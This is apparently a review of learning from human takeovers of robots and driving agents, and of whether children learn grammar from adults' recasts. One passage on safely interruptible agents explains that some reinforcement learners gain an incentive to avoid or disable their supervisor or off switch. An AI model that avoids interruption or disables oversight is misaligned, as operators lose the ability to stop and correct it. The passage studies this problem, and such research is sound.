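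The researchers chose the exponents, which set the weight of each kind of evidence, by trying several values. For corrections in the first 90% of the planned motion, the combination located the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. When they included corrections from the last 10%, the combination did worse than the grip and first movement alone. The arm was usually close to the hole by the time of these late corrections, so the position of the person's hand was nearly enough to identify the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot had data on where the person let go.

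Most corrections came late in the motion. When Wang and Fitzgerald later kept only those in the first 90% of the motion, 876 remained, about a quarter of the total. So timing helped with a minority of the corrections, and only until the person finished making them. Timing might add more in a task where the end point doesn't reveal the goal, but the study used only one task.

### How approval falls before a correction

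Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 corrections to compare two assumptions about how a person's approval of the robot changes before each correction. The first, already described, is that approval declines steadily. The second, called peak and drop, is that approval rises until some moment, then falls until the person steps in. The person never reports when the peak was, so the learner has to alternate between estimating its timing and refitting the values.

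They also learned values from what came after the intervention, on the assumption that the person preferred the corrected motion to the one the robot had planned. One version compared the two motions as wholes and the other at 30 matching points. The table gives average results for inferring the goal, where a lower mismatch is better, and for forecasting how soon the correction would come:

| Evidence used | Mismatch with the true goal | Forecasting error |
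|---|---|---|
| After the intervention, 30 matching points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| After the intervention, whole motions | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before the intervention, peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The correction was more informative about the person's goal than what happened before it, but less informative about when the person would step in. A version that kept both sets of values did about as well on each test as the best version with only one set, and better than an adaptation of MILE. The results for most versions, including this one, also held for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

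Steady decline beat peak and drop on both tests, but that doesn't establish that people's approval falls from the start. Every run in the forecasting test ended in a correction, and most corrections in this experiment came late, so any value that steadily decreases with time would forecast them fairly well, even if it had nothing to do with approval. Scrambling the order of the values made forecasts worse for five of the six versions. That would happen if people respond to the robot's recent history, but it would also happen if the values only tracked elapsed time. Runs in which nobody intervened would provide a stricter test, because a value that only tracked elapsed time would predict corrections there too.

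### What a takeover means when it has several possible causes

A Bayesian calculation shows how much these rival causes matter for the boundary. Suppose the delivery robot's behaviour at a given place is fine 90% of the time, too slow 6%, not the supervisor's way 3% and forbidden 1%. The third column gives an assumed chance that the supervisor takes over in each case. Multiplying it by the starting probability, then dividing by the total, gives the probability of each cause after a takeover:

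| Cause | Before | Chance of a takeover | After a takeover | If progress had stalled | If progress was normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 90% | 0.5% | 12% | 2% | 20% |
| Too slow | 6% | 30% | 47% | 89% | 9% |
| Not the supervisor's way | 3% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 27% |
| Forbidden | 1% | 95% | 25% | 5% | 43% |

The takeover is strong evidence that the behaviour was forbidden, since it makes this 25 times as likely as before. But in three cases out of four the supervisor had some other reason, because slow behaviour is much more common than forbidden behaviour.

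The last two columns add what the robot was doing before the takeover, assuming that its log shows a stall in 90% of cases where it was too slow and in 10% of the others. The chance that the behaviour was forbidden is 5% if the takeover follows a stall and 43% if it interrupts normal progress. A learner that records only the moment of the takeover can't distinguish these cases.

Repetition also helps distinguish prohibitions from preferences. Suppose the robot repeats the behavior at the same place the next day, while the supervisor is watching and the cause of the first takeover still applies. A second takeover raises the chance of a prohibition from 25% to 58%. If the supervisor doesn't take over, the chance falls to 2%, because people enforce prohibitions much more consistently than preferences.

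How a person drives after taking over is often the clearest sign of why they stepped in. Suppose the robot halts at 4 metres on the 10-metre line, where the boundary is at 7, and after 15 seconds the supervisor takes over and drives it to 6 metres. This shows that the 2 metres past the takeover point are acceptable, so a learner that put the boundary at that point would be wrong, and 3 metres too restrictive. A stop at the same point would not show this, and the learner would have only the stall to suggest that the supervisor had lost patience.

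## Does an earlier or a later takeover teach the agent more?

The timing of a takeover shifts the boundary an agent infers and determines which situations enter the training data. The second effect matters even for an agent that only copies the person, without inferring a boundary.

Suppose the delivery robot drives well except on a ramp, which it reaches at step 60 of a 100-step route and leaves at step 80. A person who takes over drives the rest of the route, and the engineer can record at most 1,200 of the person's actions. If the person waits until step 75, the robot will have slipped off the side of the ramp, and freeing it will take 15 extra steps.

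| Takeover | Actions per run | Runs | Actions on the ramp | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 100 | 12 | 240 | 20% |
| Step 50 | 50 | 24 | 480 | 40% |
| Step 75 | 40 | 30 | 150 | 12.5% |

If a person takes over at the start, they use most of the budget on pavement the robot already handles, and they hide its mistakes because it never reaches the ramp on its own. If they wait until step 75, they record a lot of rescue work and only the last quarter of the ramp, so the robot never learns how to drive onto it.

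### A test with fixed takeover times

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of takeover timing while developing TimelyDAgger, their robot-gated method. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and put an object away, but the object lay at an angle that the arm's training had not covered. An expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers then trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. The success rate after training was 42% when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

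No fixed takeover step would suit every task. The arm needed help at the beginning when the researchers moved the drawer's handle, and at the end when they moved the place where the object belonged.

The expert in these simulations was an oracle, a program that the researchers assumed could complete the task from any takeover state. A human might fail to recover from a difficult state, so the simulations may understate the disadvantage of taking over late.

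### How TimelyDAgger chooses the moment

TimelyDAgger works with vision-language-action models. One part of such a model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a list of numbers, called features, to the part that generates movements. Zhao and colleagues monitor these features because an unusual image can appear long before the robot needs help, while inconsistent movements may appear only after it has made a mistake.

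The program first uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the features vary most during successful demonstrations. If z is the current list of features, μ their average and P the projection onto those directions, then

score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖.

The score is the length of whatever the usual directions can't account for. If there were only two features and they always rose and fell together in the demonstrations, the demonstrations would lie along a diagonal line, and the score would be the distance from that line. The program takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and sets the first threshold at a high quantile of these values. With the 95% quantile, about one successful run in 20 would trigger an unnecessary request.

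When the score passes the threshold, the expert takes over for the rest of the run. The program then looks for two cues in the expert's first few actions:

- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late.
- If the policy would have acted much as the expert did throughout these first steps, the request probably came too early.

The program sets y to 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 if it finds neither cue. Undoing takes priority if both appear. The update is

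new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers the threshold by 9.5% and an early one raises it by 10.5%, so one of each leaves it where it was. The threshold stops drifting when the two cues are equally common.

The expert therefore doesn't have to say whether the takeover came too early or too late. But only a takeover can change the threshold, so if the threshold is so high that the robot fails without asking for help, the program gets no cue to lower it.

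Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of collecting data on 11 simulated tasks with up to three pretrained policies, giving 15 combinations in all. Each method supplied the same number of expert actions. Averaging the published success rates over the 15 combinations gives:

| Source of the expert's actions | Average success after training |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeover after a failure, standing in for human gating | 47% |
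| Diff-DAgger, which asks for help when the policy's own training loss is high | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

TimelyDAgger scored highest in 13 of the 15 combinations. Takeovers after a failure did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of them, which suggests that such takeovers can be poor training data. This is weaker evidence about human supervisors, because a fixed rule decided when the "human" stepped in. The people Teegavarapu and colleagues observed tended to take over when progress stalled, which can happen well before a failure.

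The researchers also calculated the share of expert actions that covered the changed part of each task and stayed close to a successful example, a measure similar to the last column of the ramp table. Methods with a higher share usually succeeded more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. An engineer could therefore compare takeover rules before retraining the agent, though someone would first have to mark the relevant part of the task.

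On a physical robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it between grippers and plug it in, TimelyDAgger again did best when the socket was moved to two new positions. Human gating came second this time, ahead of complete demonstrations. These results are weaker evidence than the simulations because they come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method.

### Taking over while there is still a way out

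In driving, a late takeover may fail to prevent the crash. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based driving model in a simulator with a program as the expert. They checked whether the expert's plan would have avoided the model's crashes. It would have done so in 95.4% of cases between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact, but in only 58% in the last 0.4 seconds.

Their rule lets the model continue until it needs help, but no longer. When the expert predicts a collision that calls for emergency braking, the program simulates the next couple of seconds:

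1. If braking on the current path would prevent the collision, the model keeps control.
2. If braking isn't enough, the program tries paths shifted sideways by up to 3 metres. At junctions it also tries slowing down without stopping. If one of these plans avoids the collision and impact is less than a second away, the expert takes over. For impacts between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, the program must find such a plan in two of four consecutive frames.
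3. If no plan works and impact is less than a second away, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Delaying the takeovers in step 2 by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the other road user from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the rule prescribes did not clearly help. The rule therefore places the takeover close to the last moment when a rescue usually works.

That experiment measured how well the expert prevented crashes, not how much the model learned. The best evidence on learning comes from a comparison with equal amounts of data. Removing the data collected under this rule lowered the success rate on the test routes from 73.3% by 7.7 percentage points, while cutting the full dataset to the same size lowered it by only 1.5 points. A rival set of triggers, which tended to fire earlier, collected about three times as much data but produced a success rate of only 67.4%. Zhong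 and colleagues suspect that early takeovers kept the model out of the dangerous situations it most needed to learn about. In Spencer and colleagues' simulations, supervisors with an intermediate threshold for intervening also taught more than eager or passive ones.

### Stepping in on a forecast

A supervisor who can see where the agent is heading can act before anything goes wrong. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) displayed the path a simulated car was predicted to take over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. The person took over if the path led to a crash or off the road.

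Takeovers based on a forecast worsen the usual problem with early corrections. The person steers from a state that is still safe, so the recordings contain few of the dangerous states that an unsupervised agent would reach. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with predicted states. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 centimetres from the kerb and would move 5 centimetres closer with each step, and the person steers it gently away. The method records a preference for the person's action over the robot's at 60 centimetres and also at the predicted distances of 55, 50, 45 and 40, although the robot never reached them.

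If a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ the agent's and π(a | s) the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the loss for each recorded preference is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the agent's. A second loss trains the policy to copy what the person did in the states where they had control.

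The number of predicted states, L, involves a trade-off. More of them cover more of the danger, but the labels become less reliable. At 40 centimetres, the person might have steered harder than they did at 60. Cai and colleagues prove that, for small enough β, the policy's shortfall compared with the person is of order

√(ε + label error) + coverage error,

where ε measures how imperfectly the policy fits the preferences. A larger L reduces the coverage error and increases the label error. In the driving tests, L = 4 worked best.

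With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 training steps, or 12 minutes. The person had controlled it for 2,900 of those steps. The best of the other methods reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. In a separate test with a program as the supervisor, the full method reached 81%, copying alone 42% and preferences alone 4%. The predicted states therefore help a lot, but they can't replace the person's real actions. The method assumes that the person's action is always correct, and all of these tests were in simulation.

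Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, used forecasts with a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that overlays the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement on the room, and takes over if the plan looks wrong. The policy keeps producing new plans while the person is in control. The method counts each of these plans as rejected, except the one on display when the person lets go, which it counts as accepted. Training teaches the policy to prefer the arm's actual movement over the rejected plan. The movement and the plan start from the same real position, so the method doesn't have to assume that one correction suits several predicted states.

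The researchers varied the timing and the learning method separately on four tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Each policy learned from five runs with corrections. The table averages their success rates over the four tasks, with 100 trials behind each figure:

| How the operator decided when to correct | Copying the corrections | Preferring corrections to rejected plans |
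|---|---|---|
| By watching the robot | 37% | 31% |
| By watching the forecast | 40% | 54% |
| Three runs of the first kind, two of the second | 52% | 12% |

When the learner only copied the corrections, correcting earlier made almost no difference, and a mixture of early and late corrections worked best. When the learner also used the rejected plans, early corrections were much better and the mixture did worst, for unclear reasons. Whether an early takeover teaches more therefore depends on how the learner uses it. The comparison doesn't completely isolate timing, since only the operators who corrected early had the headset. Five runs is also a small sample.

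Policies that copied late corrections also made unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong. They made 214 of these in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 for policies that copied early corrections. Recovery movements are useful after a mistake, which is why RaC's operators record them deliberately. The count covers only successful runs, so it can't show which policies recovered better when they needed to.

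### What an interruption hides

A successful takeover prevents the outcome that would have shown it was needed. If a person grabs the controls when a robot is 40 centimetres from the kerb, the log shows that the robot drifted and then returned to the middle of the pavement. The log would look the same whether the robot had been about to fall into the road or about to correct itself. It also doesn't show whether the takeover prevented a scratch or a death.

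Zhong and colleagues found that well-timed takeovers suppressed the failures they wanted the model to learn from, so they collected data in a second, separate run, in which the expert waited to take over until the car had crashed or broken a traffic rule. The program then calculated what the expert would have done at each moment in the two seconds before each failure. Leaving out these examples lowered success by 5.6 points. Researchers can let a simulated car crash as often as they like, but the supervisor of a real robot has to rely on substitutes for actual failures, such as Cai and colleagues' predicted states or RLIF's penalty for each takeover.

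Deleting the interrupted runs doesn't help. Suppose the robot tries a shortcut 100 times and the person stops the 10 attempts that would have ended in the road. The remaining 90 all went well, so a robot that learned only from those would conclude that the shortcut is always safe. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias.

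### Why some learners ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong wanted operators to be able to interrupt an agent without changing what it learns about its task. In their example, a robot can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in is more valuable, but it rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. They wanted the robot to keep preferring the outdoor job, as it would if nobody ever interrupted it.

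Whether it does so depends on how it estimates value. In a simplified version with one job per day, sorting earns 0.6 and the day ends. Going outside earns 0, and carrying a box in at the next step earns 1. A shutdown earns 0. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move their estimate of an action's value towards a target after each step:

Q-learning's target: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

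Sarsa's target: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken).

Orseau and Armstrong treat the shutdown as an action that the operator forces the robot to take. Once outside, the robot thus has two possible actions, carrying a box, with a value of 1, and shutting down, with a value of 0. Both algorithms learn these values correctly, but they differ about the step before:

| | Value of sorting inside | Value of going outside | Choice |
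|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.6 | 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.45 | Stay inside |

Q-learning uses the best next action even when the operator prevented it, so the rain doesn't change its estimate. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, which makes the interruptions part of its policy. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa corrects this with a small change, drawing the next action in the target from the robot's own policy regardless of what the operator made it do. Once the robot reliably chooses to carry boxes, its estimate for going outside is also 0.9.

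The result depends on which action the log records. If the log lists "carry a box" with a reward of 0 whenever the operator steps in, carrying appears to be worth only 0.5 on average. Q-learning then also gives going outside a value of 0.45, and the agent stays indoors.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to other ways of changing an agent's actions. They showed that whether an algorithm ignores these changes depends on the equation it is designed to satisfy. Methods that only search for the policy with the highest total reward take interruptions into account, so they have an incentive to avoid or disable the supervisor. Algorithms that ignore interruptions lack this incentive, but they also ignore damage that changes their actions. Q-learning and a version of Safe Sarsa left their off switch alone in one test, but in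 another they drank whisky that made their later movements erratic.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly. If it doesn't, an agent that ignores interruptions can't learn from them what the reward leaves out. For example, if the delivery robot uses Q-learning and is rewarded only for speed, it may go on valuing the short cut across the kerb even though the person keeps steering it away. RLIF avoids this by treating the intervention as a penalty.

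The guarantee for Q-learning also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. If the operator shut the robot down every time it went outside, the robot would never discover that carrying a box is worth 1. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail at random during training, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In a warehouse, these failures mean a few boxes get wet, but at the kerb they would sometimes let the robot drive into the road.

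## Do children learn from recasts, and how do recasts compare with takeovers?

A takeover is hard to miss, because control of the robot passes to the person. A child who says "he goed home" and hears "yes, he went home" gets no such signal, since the adult agrees with the child while supplying the right verb. Recasts can work as negative evidence only if adults produce them more often after errors than after correct sentences, and only if children notice the recasts and change how they speak. Psychologists have argued about both conditions for more than fifty years.

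The argument is part of a larger dispute about how much of grammar is inborn. In 1957 B. F. Skinner proposed that adults teach children to talk by rewarding closer and closer approximations to correct speech. Noam Chomsky replied two years later that he could find no support for the idea that children need such careful shaping. The reasoning behind Gold's theorem implies that if nobody corrects children's grammar, something in the child's mind must rule out grammars that are too permissive. If adults do correct it, some of the inborn constraints that linguists have proposed may be unnecessary.

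### How adults respond to errors

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied transcripts of three children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. The parents' explicit approval or disapproval depended on what the child meant and whether it was true, not on whether the sentence was grammatical. In a later recording of another family, for example, a boy said "orange juice" and his mother corrected him on the facts: "No. That one's not orange."

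Brown and Hanlon wanted to test theories like Skinner's. Watkins (1987) points out in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* that other researchers then used the result to argue that children get little guidance of any kind about grammar. Their conclusion goes beyond the data, because an adult can reveal an error without calling it wrong.

Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, looked for these less direct signals in 40 mother–child pairs, ten at each age from two to five. They confirmed that mothers' explicit approval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. But mothers of two-year-olds, unlike mothers of older children, repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones.

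A repetition can confirm what the child said or question it, and the two may affect a child differently. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, therefore used intonation to separate them. They recorded four two-year-olds at home and classified each mother's first reply to each utterance or run of utterances. The first two columns of the table count explicit verdicts, and the other three sort the same replies by type:

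| Child | Explicit approval | Explicit correction | Repetition | Clarification question | Moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 14% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Amy | 10% | 5% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Ben | 19% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| Jim | 14% | 3% | 17% | 18% | 66% |

Explicit corrections were rare, and followed correct utterances at least as often as faulty ones. The other replies were more informative. All four mothers most often moved on with the conversation after a correct utterance, and three of them most often asked a clarification question after a faulty one. Demetras and colleagues argue that a two-year-old could notice this difference without knowing any grammar. A child talks to get something done, so a reply that holds up the conversation is unwelcome however it is worded.

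Other studies from the 1980s found similar patterns, including one of 20 parent–child pairs by Sharon Penner and one by John Neil Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) summarises five of them. Adults are more likely to recast a young child's sentence when it is ungrammatical, answering "See ball" with "See the ball", and more likely to repeat it exactly or change the subject when it is grammatical. The studies defined their categories differently, so it is hard to say how closely they agree.

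The pattern also has large gaps. Watkins describes a 1986 study of one mother who repeated or questioned 53% of her child's errors but gave no negative feedback after 37%. *Limits on negative information in language input* reports that expansions and clarification questions were more common after errors for Adam and Eve but not for Sarah. Even for Adam and Eve, these responses made up a small share of the replies to errors, and they seemed to disappear while the children were still making the same mistakes.

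### How much one reply tells a child

In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) accepted for the sake of argument that adults respond differently to errors than to grammatical sentences. He calculated that a child would still have to say the same sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide from those responses, with reasonable certainty, that it was ungrammatical.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose a mother repeats 21% of her child's ill-formed sentences and 12% of the well-formed ones, which is close to the rates reported for two-year-olds. The likelihood ratio of a reply is the chance of getting it after an ill-formed sentence divided by the chance of getting it after a well-formed one:

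repetition: 0.21 / 0.12 = 1.75

no repetition: 0.79 / 0.88 = 0.90.

Each reply multiplies the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical by its ratio. Even odds are a reasonable starting point for some errors. In the transcripts that Morgan and colleagues analysed, Adam, Eve and Sarah left out the article before a noun that needed one ("I want ball") 46–49% of the time. Starting from even odds, one repetition raises the probability of an error to 64%, and nine in a row would be enough to reach odds of 99 to 1.

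But nine in a row almost never happens, because the mother lets about four in five errors pass, and each of those counts slightly in the sentence's favour. If a child says an ill-formed sentence 100 times, the mother repeats it about 21 times and does something else 79 times. The odds after that are 1.75²¹ × (0.79/0.88)⁷⁹, or about 25 to 1. The number of replies needed for 99 to 1 is on average

N = ln 99 / (0.21 × ln 1.75 + 0.79 × ln(0.79/0.88)) ≈ 142.

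The same arithmetic applies to supervisors. An idealised supervisor intervenes on 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, roughly as RLIF's simulated supervisor did. The last column uses assumed figures for a supervisor who misses most bad actions.

| | Mother's repetitions | Idealised supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to bad behaviour | 21% | 95% | 30% |
| Responds to good behaviour | 12% | 5% | 5% |
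| Likelihood ratio of a response | 1.75 | 19 | 6 |
| Probability of bad behaviour after one response | 64% | 95% | 86% |
| Probability of bad behaviour after no response | 47% | 5% | 42% |
| Observations needed for 99 to 1 | 142 | 2 | 14 |

Two takeovers by the idealised supervisor are enough, since 19 × 19 = 361. Real supervisors are less reliable. If a supervisor misses 70% of bad actions, the robot needs about seven times as many observations.

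The chance that a takeover followed a bad action also depends on how common bad actions are. A trained robot behaves badly much less often than a two-year-old leaves out "a" or "the". If only 1% of the robot's actions are bad, then after one takeover by the idealised supervisor there is just a 16% chance that the action was bad.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each sentence as a separate question, so a child who has learned that "I want ball" is wrong must start again with "I want cup". If the child instead asks whether nouns like these need an article, the replies to every omission help answer the same question. In transcripts covering one year of sessions, Adam left out an article 2,077 times, and his parents would have heard him do so far more often. Even a weak signal could then answer the question within weeks. But the child must already suspect that the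 article is the problem, because a reply to "I want ball" could equally be about the verb or the choice of toy.

It also counts only whether the mother repeated the sentence, not how she changed it, even though a recast contains the word the child left out. Marcus's figure therefore applies to a child who tallies replies without comparing their wording with the original sentence.

One of Marcus's two further objections was that no kind of feedback reaches every child, at every age, for every type of error. Since nearly all children learn to speak, he concluded that they can't depend on such feedback and must have internal ways of unlearning errors. This is a good argument that recasts aren't necessary, but it doesn't show whether they help the children who get them. Watkins distinguishes four claims that are easily confused: that the feedback exists, that children could use it, that they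 do use it, and that they need it. The studies of how parents reply support only the first.

The other objection was that the apparent feedback may result from how researchers sort replies. Almost everything parents say is grammatical, so when a parent repeats a child's exact words, those words were almost certainly grammatical too. Exact repetitions would therefore follow correct sentences more often than incorrect ones even if parents paid no attention to grammar.

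If exact repetitions follow correct sentences more often, a child who could recognise a repetition would learn something from it, whatever the reason for the pattern. The objection is stronger against recasts. Researchers call a reply a recast because it fixes an error, and they recognise the error because they know English. The child can't sort replies this way without already having the knowledge that the recast is supposed to provide.

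### Can a child recognise a recast?

Morgan and colleagues divide the child's task into three steps. The child has to tell recasts apart from other replies, take them as corrections, and work out what to change in their own grammar. None of these steps is easy, because a recast has no distinctive form. "The ball is red" is a recast only if the child has just said something like "ball red".

They give two exchanges to show how a child could be misled. In one, the child says "What that can do?" and the parent answers "What can that do?" In the other, the child says "He turned the light on" and the parent answers "Yes, he turned on the light." Both parents keep the meaning and rearrange the words, but only the first child made a mistake. Parents also rephrase their own sentences. A child who took every rephrasing as a correction would soon hear adults use the same forms they had just seemed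 to correct.

A recast can also leave other errors uncorrected. In one example that Morgan and colleagues use to define their categories, a child says "Sun fall down" and the adult replies, "The sun fall down? Well, yes, it looks like it." The adult adds the article but repeats the faulty verb. If the child takes the change as a correction, they could take the unchanged part as approval and wrongly learn that the verb was correct.

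What children say next gives more direct evidence that they notice recasts. In 2003 Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark examined recordings of five children, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones. The children sometimes took up the corrected form, sometimes acknowledged it with a word like "yeah", and sometimes objected because the adult had misunderstood them. This shows that they were checking the reply against what they had meant. But a "yeah" may only confirm that the adult understood, so it doesn't show that the child noticed the corrected form.

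Children can also react to much fainter hints. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* describes children changing their answers when the adult asking the question knows the answer. In an archive of transcribed conversations, words such as "right" and "yes" outnumbered "wrong" and "no" by about 20 to 1. When adults so rarely say "no", it would make sense for children to take a follow-up question as a hint that something is wrong. These answers were about facts, though, and a doubtful fact is easier to notice than a missing article.

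### Do recasts change how children speak later?

Morgan and colleagues argued that this question could settle the others, because if recasts eliminate errors, children must somehow be recognising the recasts. They followed two errors in the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah. One was leaving out articles, which they studied in more than 9,000 uses of nouns. The other was leaving out or misplacing the auxiliary verb in questions, as in "What that can do?"

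Morgan and colleagues looked at what the children said immediately after single recasts, and at whether the number of recasts predicted how often the children got the construction right 2 to 12 weeks later. More recasts were followed by a lower share of correct uses. The researchers concluded that recasts don't work as corrections.

Bohannon, Padgett and colleagues (1996), in *Useful evidence on negative evidence*, tested the regression methods that Morgan and colleagues had used on simulated children whose response to recasts was known. They generated records from four models, in which recasts determined all of the learning, added to other learning, interfered with it, or made no difference. The methods couldn't distinguish the four kinds of record. Bohannon and colleagues therefore regard the original result as uninterpretable, although they accept the counts of when parents recast.

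Errors cause recasts, and recasts may also affect errors. Suppose a child begins to attempt longer sentences and makes more mistakes for a couple of months. The parents have more to recast from the first week, so frequent recasts are followed by weeks of poor grammar that they didn't cause. Similarly, test drivers took over from self-driving cars more often when the system was failing more often, which isn't evidence that the takeovers caused the failures. The effect of corrections is therefore hard to measure when the researcher can't control when they happen.

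Experiments get around this because the researcher decides when children hear the correct form. Matthew Saxton's contrast theory (1997) holds that the correct form helps because it comes directly after the child's error. When a child says "he goed" and an adult immediately says "he went", the two forms compete to express the same meaning, and the child can see that the adult prefers "went". Hearing "went" an hour later would show the child only that the word exists. Saxton taught 36 children six invented verbs with irregular past tenses. For some verbs, the children heard the irregular form directly after making an error, and for others they heard it without making an error first. They used the correct form more often, and repeated their errors less, when it had directly followed an error.

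The verbs were invented, so the children couldn't have learned the forms anywhere else. But Saxton measured only immediate effects, and a child might copy a form they have just heard without giving up the old one.

In 2005 Saxton and colleagues looked for lasting effects by recording 12 two-year-olds in ordinary conversation twice, 12 weeks apart, and examining 13 kinds of grammatical error. For three of the 13, children who had received more corrective replies had improved more. Merely hearing adults use the correct forms was not associated with improvement for any of the 13. If corrections had no effect, and the 13 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one in 40 such studies would find three or more positive results. The association is therefore probably not just chance, but the study found none for the other ten kinds of error. It was also observational,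 like that of Morgan and colleagues, and parents who correct more may differ in other ways.

Adults learning a second language are easier to assign to groups at random than children. In *Do Recasts Provide Second Language Learners with Negative Evidence*, Sakai (2015) randomly assigned 97 Japanese university students who were learning English. He chose two errors that their first language was likely to encourage: putting adjectives in the wrong order and using a passive construction that English doesn't allow. One group received recasts, another heard correct examples that didn't follow an error, a third received recasts with extra examples, and a fourth received examples that made the correct form more noticeable.

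The students who only heard correct examples did not improve on any measure. Those who received recasts did moderately better than them at rejecting wrongly ordered adjectives in an untimed test. Recasts gave no advantage for the passives, or when students had to speak or repeat sentences. The results therefore support contrast theory on only one of the two structures and one of the three tests. Ten examples of each structure may have been too few. And since untimed tests let people think about rules, even the positive result may be weak evidence about how toddlers learn.

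Speech therapists deliberately use recasts with children who have developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning language. *Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy* reviews research on this practice. In one comparison, children made gains on grammatical elements a partner had recast, but not on those they had only heard the partner use. In another, adding examples for children to hear brought no benefit beyond that of recasts alone. One explanation is that a recast immediately contrasts the adult's version with the child's, so the child doesn't have to hold their own in memory while waiting for the adult's. According to the review, the studies differ too much to rank the techniques.

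The experiments favour Saxton's view that a correct form teaches more when it directly follows an error. They don't show how much of a typical child's grammar comes from recasts, because therapists and experimenters provide recasts on purpose and parents often don't provide them.

### Which errors need correcting?

A child could overcome the error in the report's example, "he goed home", without any correction. Watkins describes the linguist C. L. Baker's distinction between benign errors, like this one, and "embarrassing" ones. A benign error has an exact replacement that the child will keep hearing. If the child assumes that a verb normally has only one past tense, every "went" they hear is evidence against "goed". Steven Pinker built a similar assumption into his theory of learning, which Watkins reviews.

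Ramscar et al. (2013) describe how children could also unlearn errors from what adults don't say. Much of what people learn comes from the difference between what they expect and what happens. A child who thinks the plural of "mouse" is "mouses" will expect to hear "mouses" whenever adults talk about more than one mouse. Each time the adults say "mice" instead, the child gets evidence that "mouses" is wrong. This requires no reply to the child, but it works only where the child has a definite expectation.

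Embarrassing errors are harder to recover from. English speakers say both "John gave Sam a dish" and "John gave a dish to Sam". They say "John donated a painting to the museum", but "John donated the museum a painting" is wrong. No single word replaces the faulty sentence, and a child may not have heard it yet only by chance. Children do make such errors, although Baker proposed that they never do because they would have no way to recover from them. The psychologist Melissa Bowerman recorded her own child at two and a half saying, "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry."

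Pinker argued that children learn which verbs allow the shorter pattern. Roughly, the verb has to be short or stressed on its first syllable, and the person named right after it has to end up with the thing. So "Mom made Phil the cake" is fine, but "Mom stirred Phil the cake" is not. The rule wrongly excludes "radioed" and wrongly allows "choose".

Watkins notes that the structures for which negative evidence seems most necessary are ones children master late, but nearly all the studies of parents' replies observed two-year-olds. The replies also become less informative as children get older, at least in the data of Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues. Recasts may therefore be most common for the errors that children could correct without them.

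### Testing the signal on a language model

Researchers can't raise one group of children with recasts and another without, but they can do something similar with language models. Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, describes such work using clarification requests, as when a child says "Need some milk", a parent says "Hm?", and the child tries again, "I need some milk".

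The researchers first had three people judge whether children's utterances in 20 transcripts were grammatical in context. They then trained a model to reproduce these judgements and used it to label 276,200 utterances from 321 children. In at least 40% of the errors, the child left out something obligatory, such as the subject. The usual tests of a language model's grammar concentrate on other mistakes. In one example, the model has to choose between "the dogs in the park are jumping" and "the dog in the park are jumping".

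The researchers next trained a second model on real conversations to predict whether a caregiver would respond to an utterance with a clarification request. They used its predictions as the reward in further training a small language model that had already learned from speech addressed to children. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* reports that the small model produced more grammatical utterances after this training than before it.

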